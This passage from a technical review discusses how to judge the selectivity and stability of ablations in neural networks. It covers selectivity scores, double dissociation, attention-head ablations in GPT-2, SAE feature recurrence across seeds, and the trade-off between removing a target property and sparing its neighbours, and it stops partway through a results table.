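Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to the method itself. Ablating one unit reveals little if other units carry the same information, and it only tests a network that trained with that unit in place. They instead changed the training, adding a term to the loss that rewards or penalises selective activation in all units at once. Penalising it raised the test accuracy of one network by over 2 per cent, and in another it cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy.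 Rewarding it lowered accuracy in every network. So a network can classify well without very selective units. This doesn't contradict the result about beds, which concerns what one trained network uses. But Leavitt and Morcos also point out that in the earlier work, the class on which accuracy fell was not always the class the unit was selective for. Even where selective activation predicts that accuracy will fall on *some* class, the researcher still has to measure which one.

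### Scores for selectivity

Let $\Delta_T$ be the damage an ablation does to the target and $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ the damage it does to $n$ off-target measures. Two common scores are

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \Delta_T - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_{\max} = \Delta_T - \max_i \Delta_i.$$

With tasks A and B from the opening example, both scores are 0.1 nats. If we add nine tasks that the ablation doesn't affect, the average off-target damage falls to 0.19 and $S_{\text{mean}}$ rises to 1.81, while $S_{\max}$ stays at 0.1. A researcher can therefore improve the mean score by adding tasks that nobody expected the direction to affect. Adding such tasks doesn't raise $S_{\max}$, but $S_{\max}$ depends on a single task and tends to get stricter as the number of tasks grows, which makes it hard to compare between studies.

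Selectivity can also be measured as a ratio. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network whose features are known exactly, and divided the damage to the target feature by the average change in all the others. In a well-trained SAE, the median ratio was 169. The ratio becomes infinite when the off-target change is zero, however small the target effect. A ratio of zero can be ambiguous. In a badly trained SAE, the median was zero because, for 17 of 22 features, the matching SAE entry was never active when the feature was present. Setting such an entry to zero changes nothing, which is different from a weak or unselective effect. Bal therefore reports each ratio alongside how often the entry is active.

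All these scores give equal weight to a nat lost on A and a nat lost on B, but some tasks are more fragile than others. Suppose any disturbance of a given size does about four times as much damage to A as to B. Ablating a direction with no special connection to either task might then damage A by 2.0 nats and B by 0.5, for an apparent selectivity of 1.5. Ablating control directions of equal magnitude and measuring both tasks helps correct for this. If the controls damage A by 0.4 nats and B by 0.1, the candidate does five times the controls' damage to each task, and the apparent selectivity disappears. This correction assumes that damage grows in proportion to the disturbance, and at the same rate for both tasks, which may not be true.

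The choice of metric can also make a direction look selective when it is not. If the model already gets every item of task B wrong, its accuracy on B cannot fall, so any loss of accuracy on A will look perfectly selective. Near a ceiling, the model may lose a lot of confidence without any change in accuracy, as when the probability of the right answer falls from 99 to 60 per cent. Log probability shows the change in both cases.

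### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same problem with patients. If someone with a brain injury fails task A but manages task B, task A may just be harder. They therefore look for a second patient with the reverse pattern, and the two patients together form a double dissociation. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes the best-known pair of language disorders: people with Broca's aphasia typically speak with effort and use little grammar but understand relatively well, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

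The version for directions needs two candidates, $v$ and $w$, and two tasks:

$$\Delta_A(v) > \Delta_A(w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_B(w) > \Delta_B(v).$$

Suppose that A and B both depend on one shared resource, and that neither task improves when less of it is left. If $v$ damages A more than $w$ does, ablating $v$ must leave less of the resource than ablating $w$. But if $w$ also damages B more than $v$ does, the opposite must be true. One shared resource cannot explain both results, so the tasks must depend on at least partly different things. Each comparison is between two ablations on the same task, so the argument holds even if one task is more fragile or the tasks have different scales.

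However, a double dissociation between tasks A and B does not show whether $v$ also serves other tasks, such as C and D. It is evidence that A and B differ, but only a first step towards showing that either direction is dedicated to one task.

The separation may also be partial. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares two kinds of damage of equal size, one that rotates activations and one that changes their length. Rotation mainly harmed the prediction of text, and changes of length mainly harmed syntax. Restoring the model's attention undid 28.4 per cent of the damage from rotation and 15.2 per cent of the damage from changes of length. Restoring layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, undid 13.7 per cent of the damage from rotation and 29.9 per cent of the damage from changes of length. Each repair worked better on a different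 kind of damage, as expected if the mechanisms were separate, but it still worked about half as well on the other kind, so the two mechanisms overlap.

A scoring method can also guarantee the appearance of a double dissociation. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble the speech of a patient with one type of aphasia. Across seven models and two speaking tasks, the search succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts for Broca's aphasia and 13 of 14 for Wernicke's. An attempt counted as a success if a classifier gave the output a probability above 0.5 for the chosen type. Because the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, no output can pass for both types, so finding a set of heads for each does not show that grammar and meaning break down independently. The two kinds of head set also overlap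 substantially. Separate scores for each symptom would be more informative. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares whole profiles of symptoms and finds that damage to feed-forward networks pushes the output towards vague content, stock phrases and drift from the prompt, while damage to attention produces a different profile.

### Five attention heads in GPT-2

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran a complete selectivity test on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The study ablates whole heads instead of directions, but the reasoning about selectivity is the same. A head's output has 64 dimensions and the architecture fixes its boundaries, so researchers don't have to fit it to data as they would a candidate direction.

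The target task was copying. A prompt lists four random words and then repeats the first three ("tree lamp road fish. tree lamp road"), and the model should continue with the fourth. The off-target task was addition of numbers up to 20. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 copying prompts, picked the five whose ablation reduced log probability the most, and tested those five on 100 new prompts.

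The effect on copying was real and repeatable. The rank correlation of all 144 heads' effects between the two sets of prompts was 0.974. On the new prompts, ablating one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 nats for random sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. None of 1,000 sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the selected heads (p = 0.001).

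To test specificity, Huang subtracted the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats (p = 0.078 against random sets of heads), because the damage to arithmetic was 0.273 nats, two-thirds of the damage to copying. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task, and to reporting the result whatever it was. In that run, the damage to copying was again greater than for every control set, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The high rank correlation could not have predicted this, because a head whose ablation damages every task will do so in both halves of the data.

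The same procedure gave a different answer in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads:

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small, larger run | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying minus arithmetic, selected heads (nats) | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.492 |
| p-value against random heads | 0.078 | 0.274 | 0.001 |

In DistilGPT2, ablating the selected heads worsens copying by 0.586 nats and arithmetic by only 0.094. A head ablation can therefore pass this test, so the failure in GPT-2 is evidence about that model.

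Arithmetic was not an ideal off-target task because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, compared with 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts. If Huang had scored accuracy, arithmetic could not have got worse, and any fall in copying would have looked specific. The study therefore uses log probability. But the model gave the right sum a probability of only about 1 in 1,700, and since it could not add, a further fall probably reflects general disruption, such as a weaker expectation of a number, rather than a loss of skill at addition. A second task that the model can do would be a better comparison.

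Ablating the random heads also affected copying only about a fourteenth as much, on average, as ablating the selected heads. If copying is the more fragile task, ablating heads that causes a lot of general damage would produce a larger difference between the tasks than ablating random heads, even if the damage isn't specific to copying. This could make the selected heads in DistilGPT2 look more selective than they are. The failure in GPT-2 is more convincing because it occurred even against weak controls.

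The study began with a bug. An attention layer multiplies each head's output $z_i$ by that head's part of an output matrix and adds up the results:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{12} z_i W_i.$$

To ablate head 3, one sets $z_3$ to zero before this multiplication. Huang audited an existing program that instead set 64 of the 768 entries of $a$ to zero *after* it. Every entry of $a$ mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so the program removed a slice of every head's output and left most of head 3 in place. The program still ranked the heads, but its effects were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. Ablating a direction can fail in a similar way, because projecting $v$ out of one component's output leaves whatever the other components have written along $v$.

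### 148 times a random direction

An ablation can have about 100 times the effect of its random control and still do damage almost everywhere. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some feed-forward units compute "A and B" or "A and not B" from two values between 0 and 1. This makes some units readable without an SAE. One unit in the first layer separates function words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma, from content words such as "Nintendo".

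Ablating that unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin attributes this to redundancy, because many other units carry the same distinction. Projecting the function/content axis out of the layer's output removes the distinction from all of them at once, and this did 148 times as much damage as projecting out a random direction of equal norm. But the damage was concentrated at function words by a factor of only 1.6. Projecting out a second axis, which marks sentence boundaries, did 228 times as much damage as a random direction, and that damage was concentrated at the relevant positions by a factor of 4.2.

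The factor of 148 is good evidence that the model uses something along the function/content axis, but little evidence of what it uses. The baseline for that factor is also low, because a random direction holds so little of the activation. The factor of 1.6 is the one that bears on selectivity, and it gives little support for calling this a dedicated function-word direction. It is a rough measure, though, because later attention heads can carry information about function words to other positions, so ablating even a selective direction could cause some damage elsewhere. Comparing the effect on different kinds of prediction, such as the choice of article and the choice of topic word, would be a more direct test.

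### Rival concepts as controls

Other experiments give much better evidence of selectivity. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) built prompts to compare the damage ablation does to different tasks. Each prompt contains a table that pairs languages with symbols, a passage in one of those languages, and an instruction to name the language, give its symbol, or say whether the passage contains a question mark. Only the question-mark task can be done without identifying the language. The text before the instruction is the same for all three tasks, so it cannot explain differences in damage between them.

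In Qwen3.6-27B, replacing the residual stream at layer 39 with its average for that kind of prompt cut accuracy at naming the language from 98 to 38 per cent. Accuracy fell by 12 points on the symbol question and rose by 8 on the question-mark question. Setting the output of the same layer's feed-forward network to zero lowered accuracy on the question-mark question by 22 points and left the other two accuracies unchanged, so the question-mark question was not simply too robust to damage. Together, these results are a double dissociation, though they involve whole components and two different replacement values.

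Mazaheri then tested single directions, one for each of 20 languages. Each language's direction is the one that, on average, most increases the final score of that language's name. When layer-39 activations from a prompt with a Turkish passage are inserted into a prompt with a Japanese one, the model often gives the symbol that the receiving prompt's table pairs with Turkish. If this answer depends on the Turkish direction, projecting that direction out should make the answer less common. The results table gives the fall in percentage points, as a range over three ways of pairing the prompts.

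| Direction removed at layer 39 | Fall in the inserted answer |
|---|---|
| The inserted language | 11.3 to 19.3 |
| The inserted language, made perpendicular to the other 19 | 12.7 to 21.3 |
| Random, scaled to remove an equal amount | −1.3 to 0.7 |
| Rival languages, average | −1.7 to 1.5 |
| Rival languages, worst case | 1.4 to 4.2 |

Rival directions are a demanding control because they come from the same procedure and represent the same kind of thing. They also overlap with the candidate. The average cosine between language directions is 0.50, so projecting out the Turkish direction also removes part of every other language's direction. To account for this overlap, the ablation in the second row removed only the part of the Turkish direction that the others do not share. The effect was just as large, probably because the shared part raises the scores of all languages together and does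 not affect which language scores highest.

This is strong evidence that the effect is specific to a particular language. The effect is still partial, since at least half of the inserted answers remained after the ablation. The rivals also establish selectivity only among languages, so they don't show whether projecting out the Turkish direction would also harm, for instance, the model's knowledge of Turkish geography.

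### The name features

Munigety (2026) found an effect that was more confined but too weak to change most answers in *From Correlation to Cause*. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 entries on GPT-2 small's layer 9 activations at the last word of such sentences. For each of 16 names, an SAE entry was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the wrong one.

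Ablating each of the ten most selective entries in turn lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits when the right name was the entry's own, and had almost no effect otherwise. Logits are the model's scores before it turns them into probabilities, and a loss of 0.67 roughly halves the odds in favour of the right name. The intact model prefers the right name by about 3.7 logits, or odds of 40 to 1, so halving the odds rarely changes the answer. With 15 such entries ablated together, the model still got 98 per cent of prompts right. This is the reverse of the opening example, because each entry has a clear target but the model can do the task without it.

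Part of this selectivity comes from the ablation method, because ablating an SAE entry subtracts nothing when the entry is inactive. An entry that is active only for "Mary" can therefore hardly affect prompts about "Tom". Projecting the decoder vector out of every activation would be a stricter test, because it removes the component along that vector whether or not the entry is active. The off-target prompts were also all instances of the same task, so they do not show what the entries do in ordinary text.

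As in the image networks, an entry's selectivity was a poor predictor of the effect of ablating it. The entry for "Sid" was 322 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, and ablating it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. The entry for "Jane" had a ratio of only 19, and ablating it caused a drop of 1.16. Across the ten entries, the correlation between selectivity and effect size was −0.56, but this is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09), and the least selective entry, for "Dan", also had a small effect. These results do not support ranking features by how selectively they are active, but ten entries are too few to show that more selective ones matter less.

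Munigety also reworded the sentences so that they ended "it was Tom who handed a book to". The entries remained strongly active for their own names, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 logits, the baseline for that experiment, to 0.42. For "Sid", the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

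## What must stay the same for an ablation result to count as stable?

When Munigety reworded the sentences about Mary and Tom, the SAE entry for "Sid" remained the same vector, but the effect of ablating it fell by about nine tenths. So one part of the result repeated and another did not. Four things can repeat:

- The direction repeats if a refit gives nearly the same vector, as measured by cosine.
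- The effect size repeats if ablation changes the behaviour by about the same amount.
- The ranking repeats if the same candidates come out as the most important.
- The interpretation repeats if the direction still stands for the same property on new material.

None of these implies the others. Suppose ablating a direction for grammatical number raises the loss on the choice of verb by 2.0 nats, more than ablating either of two alternatives, and impairs the model's handling of number rather than tense. Each row of the table gives a possible result of a second experiment in which only one of the four stays the same.

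| What repeats | Cosine with the first direction | Loss in nats | Rank among three | Main damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.99 | 0.3 | third | tense |
| Effect size | 0.10 | 2.0 | second | tense |
| Ranking | 0.10 | 0.3 | first | tense |
| Interpretation | 0.10 | 0.3 | third | number |

Rank correlation does not measure effect size, so the 0.974 that Huang found for attention heads would be the same if every effect had shrunk to a fifth on the new prompts. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers vision-language models towards declining to answer, also reports a very stable ranking. Its feature search found the same top five features with three random seeds, with at most two features swapping places. But all three searches used the same SAE, so the agreement does not show whether a retrained SAE would contain those features.

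### What to resample

An ablation result is stable only with respect to what was varied. Each source of variation needs its own test, which should resample the units the conclusion is meant to generalise over.

| Source of variation | Test | Unit to resample |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | Fit on one half, ablate on the other, then swap | Question, with all its responses |
| Prompt wording | Refit and retest with new templates | Template |
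| Sampling of responses | Generate several responses per prompt | Response, within each question |
| SAE training seed | Retrain the SAE, match its entries, ablate the matches | Whole SAE |
| Model training seed | Retrain the model and repeat the procedure | Whole model |
| Model family | Repeat the procedure in unrelated models | Whole model, grouped by family |

The unit matters because responses to the same question resemble each other. If each question has $m$ responses with correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent responses by a factor of

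$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten responses per question and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same question, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 5.5, so 1,000 responses are worth about 182 independent ones. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) therefore resample whole questions. They also use five paraphrases of each type of prompt. They found that lower numerical precision alone changed about one label in ten.

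Sometimes tasks need to be resampled as well as prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares rules for selecting SAE entries. It uses each rule to choose entries on four fifths of the prompts, then ablates those entries on the rest. When the analysis also resampled tasks, it could no longer distinguish between two of the rules.

An average over seeds can also hide a change in the procedure. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the selection rule chose layer 2 of a small Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer) for two fine-tuning seeds and layer 3 for two others. Ablation lowered performance by 12 to 14 per cent at layer 2 but did not lower it at layer 3. Averaging these results mixes two layers, so the difference it would suggest between the models could come from the choice of layer.

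### Three directions that failed on new data

The clearest example of an effect that disappears on new data is in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 10,178 medical questions ten times each. Liu sorted the wrong answers into false facts, broken reasoning, and "overthinking", meaning long wrong answers to questions that the model gets right in at least 60 per cent of its attempts. The analysis used the residual stream at the last token for 2,000 answers of each kind and 6,000 correct ones. Liu fitted a difference-of-means direction for each kind of failure, contrasting it with correct answers.

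A classifier identified the kind of failure 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Removing the three directions, out of 4,096 dimensions, cut its accuracy to 25.8 per cent, while removing random directions had no effect. But when Liu fitted the directions on one half of the data and removed them from the other half, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

Liu attributes the first result to overfitting. A difference of averages contains the real difference between the groups plus an accident of the sample:

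$$\hat{d} = d + e.$$

Ablating $\hat{d}$ on the sample it was fitted to also removes $e$, the chance component of that sample, which would be different in another sample. The random-direction control could not detect this problem, because random directions aren't fitted to the data.

The score of 25.8 per cent is suspiciously low, since a classifier with no information should score about 33. A likely cause is that the directions were computed from the whole sample, so removing them gives all three kinds of failure the same average in that sample. Suppose a classifier is then trained on four fifths of the examples of each kind, and the training examples of one kind average 0.1 above the common mean along some axis. The remaining fifth of that kind, used for testing, must average 0.4 below the mean, so anything the classifier learns from this difference is wrong for the test examples.

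Overfitting does not fully explain why the loss on the other half was almost zero. If both halves share a real difference, removing it should cause some loss, unless the classifier can get the information elsewhere. It probably can, because Liu found that probe directions with cosines of only 0.23 to 0.54 to the fitted ones classified the failures about as well (51.2 per cent).

A different ablation in the same study did have an effect on new data. When Liu projected out the overthinking direction at layer 16, accuracy on 1,273 test questions fell by 3.6 points (p = 0.010), with 177 answers becoming wrong and 131 becoming right. Ten random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. This is moderate evidence of a real effect, but a direction fitted slightly differently (cosine 0.86 with the original) gave a smaller fall of 2.1 points (p = 0.12).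 Liu also acknowledges that the direction may be something the model needs for correct reasoning, rather than a sign of error.

The fitted direction also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Directions fitted at different temperatures had a cosine similarity of only 0.41.

### Stable neurons that the classifier can do without

The selection of neurons can be very stable even when ablating them has almost no effect. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for the parts of BERT that help a classifier distinguish AI-written from human text. They call each of the 768 numbers at the first token in each of 12 layers a neuron, for 9,216 in total. They trained a classifier 15 times, using five data splits for each of three random seeds, with a penalty that sets most weights to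 zero. They count a neuron as stable if at least 12 of the 15 runs selected it.

For each of six text generators, 45 to 62 neurons met this definition. The average overlap between two runs (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.67 to 0.76, compared with about 0.005 or less for random sets. This somewhat overstates the stability, because two training sets from the same five-way split share three quarters of their examples.

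Blicharz and Grunwald then replaced the neurons selected in each run with their training averages in a second classifier that uses all 9,216 neurons. Accuracy fell by only 0.03 to 0.11 points for five of the generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. They also trained a new classifier on the stable neurons alone, which reached 86.5 to 97.2 per cent accuracy, against 90.5 to 98.8 per cent with all neurons. The stable neurons therefore contain most of the useful information, but the remaining neurons also contain most of it.

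The stable neurons have some effect on the second classifier. Copying their values from AI-written text into human text changed its classification 10 to 16 times as often as copying the values of random neurons, though never for more than 8.15 per cent of texts. The sets of stable neurons also differ between the models that generated the text, with overlaps from 0.00 to 0.24, so a neuron that is stable across splits and seeds for GPT-4's text may not matter for GPT-2's.

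### New wording, new direction

Rewording a task can change which components rank as most important. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ranked the connections between components of GPT-2 small by their importance for subject–verb agreement. The sentence templates formed two groups, and the most important connections overlapped substantially within each group but hardly between them. Resampling sentences from one template would not reveal this difference. Analysis settings also matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an overlap of only 0.086 after a change in how the method averages scores and replaces activations.

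Steering vectors show the opposite pattern, in which different directions have similar effects. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using seven prompt formats. Some formats included the answer, some gave an instruction and some gave examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. Refits with the same format had cosine similarities above 0.99 once there were 200 to 500 examples, so too little data does not explain the differences between formats.

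The average effects are similar, but the effects on individual prompts differ. About a third of test prompts moved in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that for many pairs of formats, the effects correlate above 0.8 across datasets, but the correlations across individual prompts are much more mixed and some are negative. Perhaps each steering vector combines a small shared component, which produces the average effect, with a larger component specific to its format. Projecting out each component separately would test this.

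What a fixed direction represents can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the direction would track truth rather than the model's upcoming answer. They then replayed a conversation in which the model makes mystical claims about chakras. Afterwards, false answers about chakras scored as *more* factual than true ones, while answers to basic science questions kept roughly their original order, so testing only general questions would have made the direction look stable.

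Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model with a related direction, fitted just before the model answers. Adding it in an empty context made the model say "yes" more often to questions about chakras, but adding it after the chakra conversation made the model say "no" more often. In a conversation about consciousness, the effect stayed much the same throughout. These results come from steering, not ablation, but they imply that an ablation tested only on short prompts could have a different effect later in a conversation.

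### Retrained models and other families

To compare ablation results across separately trained models, researchers have to repeat the whole procedure on each model. Cosines between the models' directions are not informative, because each model can arrange the same information along different axes. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares models retrained from different seeds and finds that attention heads in the middle layers vary most, while the residual stream is much more stable. That stability is encouraging for work on residual-stream directions, but similar representations do not guarantee similar ablation effects.

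Different model families can encode the same distinction differently. Liu repeated the medical analysis in Qwen2.5-7B, and a classifier could again distinguish the three kinds of failure, with 46.9 per cent accuracy. But the average cosine between the three failure directions was 0.339, compared with 0.820 in Llama. A probe best separated overthinking from correct answers at layer 5 of 28 in Qwen and layer 17 of 32 in Llama.

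### Do SAE entries recur?

An SAE adds another source of variation, because its training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for those weights. They paired the entries of two SAEs one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder vectors and between the decoder vectors. Only 42 per cent of entries were shared in Pythia-160m and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had about 131,000 entries.

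An entry can look meaningful even if it has no real counterpart in the other SAE. For example, one entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The entry it was paired with in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. On average, an entry had a match, defined as a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7, in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of entries recurred in nearly every run and 10 per cent in almost none. The higher figure probably reflects the smaller dictionary as well as the looser matching rule, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries. *Base Models Know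 How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3 per cent for an SAE with only 15 entries.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. An older design that penalises total activation, instead of fixing the number of active entries, raised the share of stable entries to 81 per cent but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training helped, but about 8 per cent of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

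Recurrence gives some evidence about function. Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking stable entries harmed next-token prediction far more than masking four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable entries are active less often. A GPT-2 with random weights had almost no stable entries, but automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that an entry reflects something the model learned.

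Unstable entries may still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 features lay in one plane. Different SAEs recovered the plane but divided it along different axes, so individual features recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable entries from different runs also span similar subspaces, but the effective dimension of these subspaces is around 60 per cent of that of the whole space, so finding the same subspace again provides little information about any particular feature.

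Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that models have a unique set of basic features, and that SAEs recover the most common ones first. In two models that turn each text into a single vector, about 70 per cent of the entries in an SAE with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their entries. If the theory is right, some entries correspond to the model's own features, but a single SAE is not enough to tell which ones.

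Successfully ablating one dictionary entry is not enough to call it "the" feature. Even a cosine of 0.7 is a loose match, because projecting out the matching vector leaves $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51 per cent, of the squared signal along the original. A better test would be to retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE) several times, ablate the closest match from each run on the same held-out prompts, and report the cosines and the range of effects. If the effect appears with only one of the dictionaries, the result applies only to that dictionary's vector, however often it repeats on new prompts.

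## Why do stability and selectivity pull against each other?

In 2010 the philosopher of science James Woodward described several ways in which causal relations differ, including stability and specificity. A relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. It is specific, in one of Woodward's senses, to the extent that the cause has a single effect and the effect a single cause. Smoking harms people under almost any conditions, but it harms them in many ways, so its link to any one disease is stable but not specific. A gene that raised the risk of just one disease, and only in people with an unusual diet, would have a specific effect that is not stable.

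Woodward also discusses an example from John Locke. Pounding an almond to paste changes its colour, but is a bad way to study that colour because it changes so much else about the almond. The colour changes in every pounded almond, so repeating the experiment does not reveal the problem.

Stability and selectivity are separate properties, so an ablation can have both, one or neither. Any tension between them has to come from how a model arranges its features and how researchers remove them.

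### Two directions that overlap

Let $t$ be the unit vector for the target property and $n$ the unit vector for a neighbouring one, with $t \cdot n = 0.6$. Projecting out $t$ erases the target completely, but it also changes the neighbour's vector to

$$n - (n \cdot t)\,t = n - 0.6\,t,$$

which has a squared length of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. The neighbour has lost 36 per cent of its signal, if we measure signal by squared length.

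To spare the neighbour, one can remove only the part of $t$ that is orthogonal to $n$. As a unit vector, this part is $u = (t - 0.6\,n)/0.8$. Since $n \cdot u = 0$, projecting out $u$ leaves the neighbour unchanged. But the target's vector becomes

$$t - (t \cdot u)\,u = t - 0.8\,u = 0.6\,n,$$

so 36 per cent of the target's signal is still there, and it now lies exactly along the neighbour's direction.

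There are also compromises between the two cuts, and the one halfway between them is surprisingly cheap:

| Direction removed | Target signal removed | Neighbour signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 100% | 36% |
| Halfway between $t$ and $u$ | 90% | 10% |
| $u$ | 64% | 0% |

The problem gets worse with more neighbours. If $k$ neighbours are mutually orthogonal and each has a cosine of $c$ with the target, an ablation that spares them all leaves a fraction $kc^2$ of the target's signal. With a cosine of 0.1, 25 neighbours leave a quarter of the signal in place, and 100 leave all of it. In a model that stores more features than it has dimensions, there may be no direction orthogonal to every feature except the target.

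### Why the fuller cut might repeat better

So far this is a tension between selectivity and completeness. Two arguments extend it to stability.

One reason is that a partial cut has different effects on different prompts. Suppose a later layer makes the model choose the plural verb whenever the activation's component along $t$ is above 0.5. One prompt has a target signal of 1, another has a target signal of 2, and neither has a neighbour signal. Projecting out $t$ sets both components to zero, so both verbs change. Projecting out $u$ leaves components of 0.36 and 0.72, so only the first verb changes. On a new set of prompts with stronger plural cues, the measured effect of the partial cut would therefore be smaller, while the effect of the full cut would be the same.

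The narrower direction, $u$, is also harder to estimate. Computing it means subtracting one fitted vector from another and scaling up the remainder, which scales up the errors too. An error in $t$ perpendicular to both $t$ and $n$ grows by a factor of 1.25 when the cosine between them is 0.6, and by a factor of 3.2 when it is 0.95. Refits of $u$ will therefore agree less well than refits of $t$.

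The other argument is that choosing candidates for their large, repeatable effects tends to favour directions that many tasks use. Suppose ablating one direction raises the loss by one nat on 95 per cent of prompts, and ablating another does so on 5 per cent. In samples of 100 prompts, the number affected has a standard deviation of about 2.2 in both cases. That is about 2 per cent of the average for the widely used direction, but 44 per cent for the rarely used one. The widely used direction will therefore give almost the same result every time, but ablating it will also harm many other tasks.

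Both of these arguments have exceptions. For example, if later layers read only $u$, the narrow cut removes everything they use, and its effect will be just as repeatable.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide some evidence for the argument about widely used directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE entries that recur across seeds more often mark structural or compositional patterns, while unstable entries tend to respond to rare surface forms. But rare forms also give an SAE fewer examples to learn from, so the instability may come from the SAE's training rather than the model.

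Peng and colleagues retrained three of their SAEs with a different seed. The retrained versions had matches for 91.8 per cent of the entries in the 512-entry dictionary, 87.0 per cent in the 4,096-entry dictionary and 54.5 per cent in the 32,768-entry dictionary. The smallest dictionary probably has broader entries, which recur more often after retraining. However, broad entries are not more stable in every respect, since only 59.2 per cent of the entries in the 512-entry dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, compared with 72.6 per cent for the 4,096-entry dictionary.

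### Completeness against selectivity in BERT

Canby and colleagues measured the first part of the tension directly, with probes that read the target and a neighbouring property before and after an intervention. They compared methods that remove a property with methods that flip it to its opposite value, such as from singular to plural. Let $\hat{P}$ be the probe's output for the target after the intervention and $P^*$ the output it should have. Completeness is

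$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*) \quad \text{for a flip}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P^*) \quad \text{for a removal}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions), and $k$ is the number of values the property can take. After a flip, $P^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1. After a removal, it gives every value the same probability. Selectivity is

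$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat{P}_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}}),$$

where the two distributions are the probe's outputs for the other property after and before the intervention, and $m$ is the largest shift possible. The harmonic mean of the two averages, $C$ and $S$, gives an overall score:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but little completeness, so the harmonic mean of the two is low. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean "reliability", but it does not measure whether a result repeats.

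The experiment used Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the grammatical number of "keys". The validation probes were trained on separate sentences, chosen so that neither noun's number predicted the other's. These probes were 99.4 per cent accurate for the subject and 88.4 per cent for the other noun. The table gives each method's scores in the final layer, at the strength that maximised its harmonic mean.

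| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
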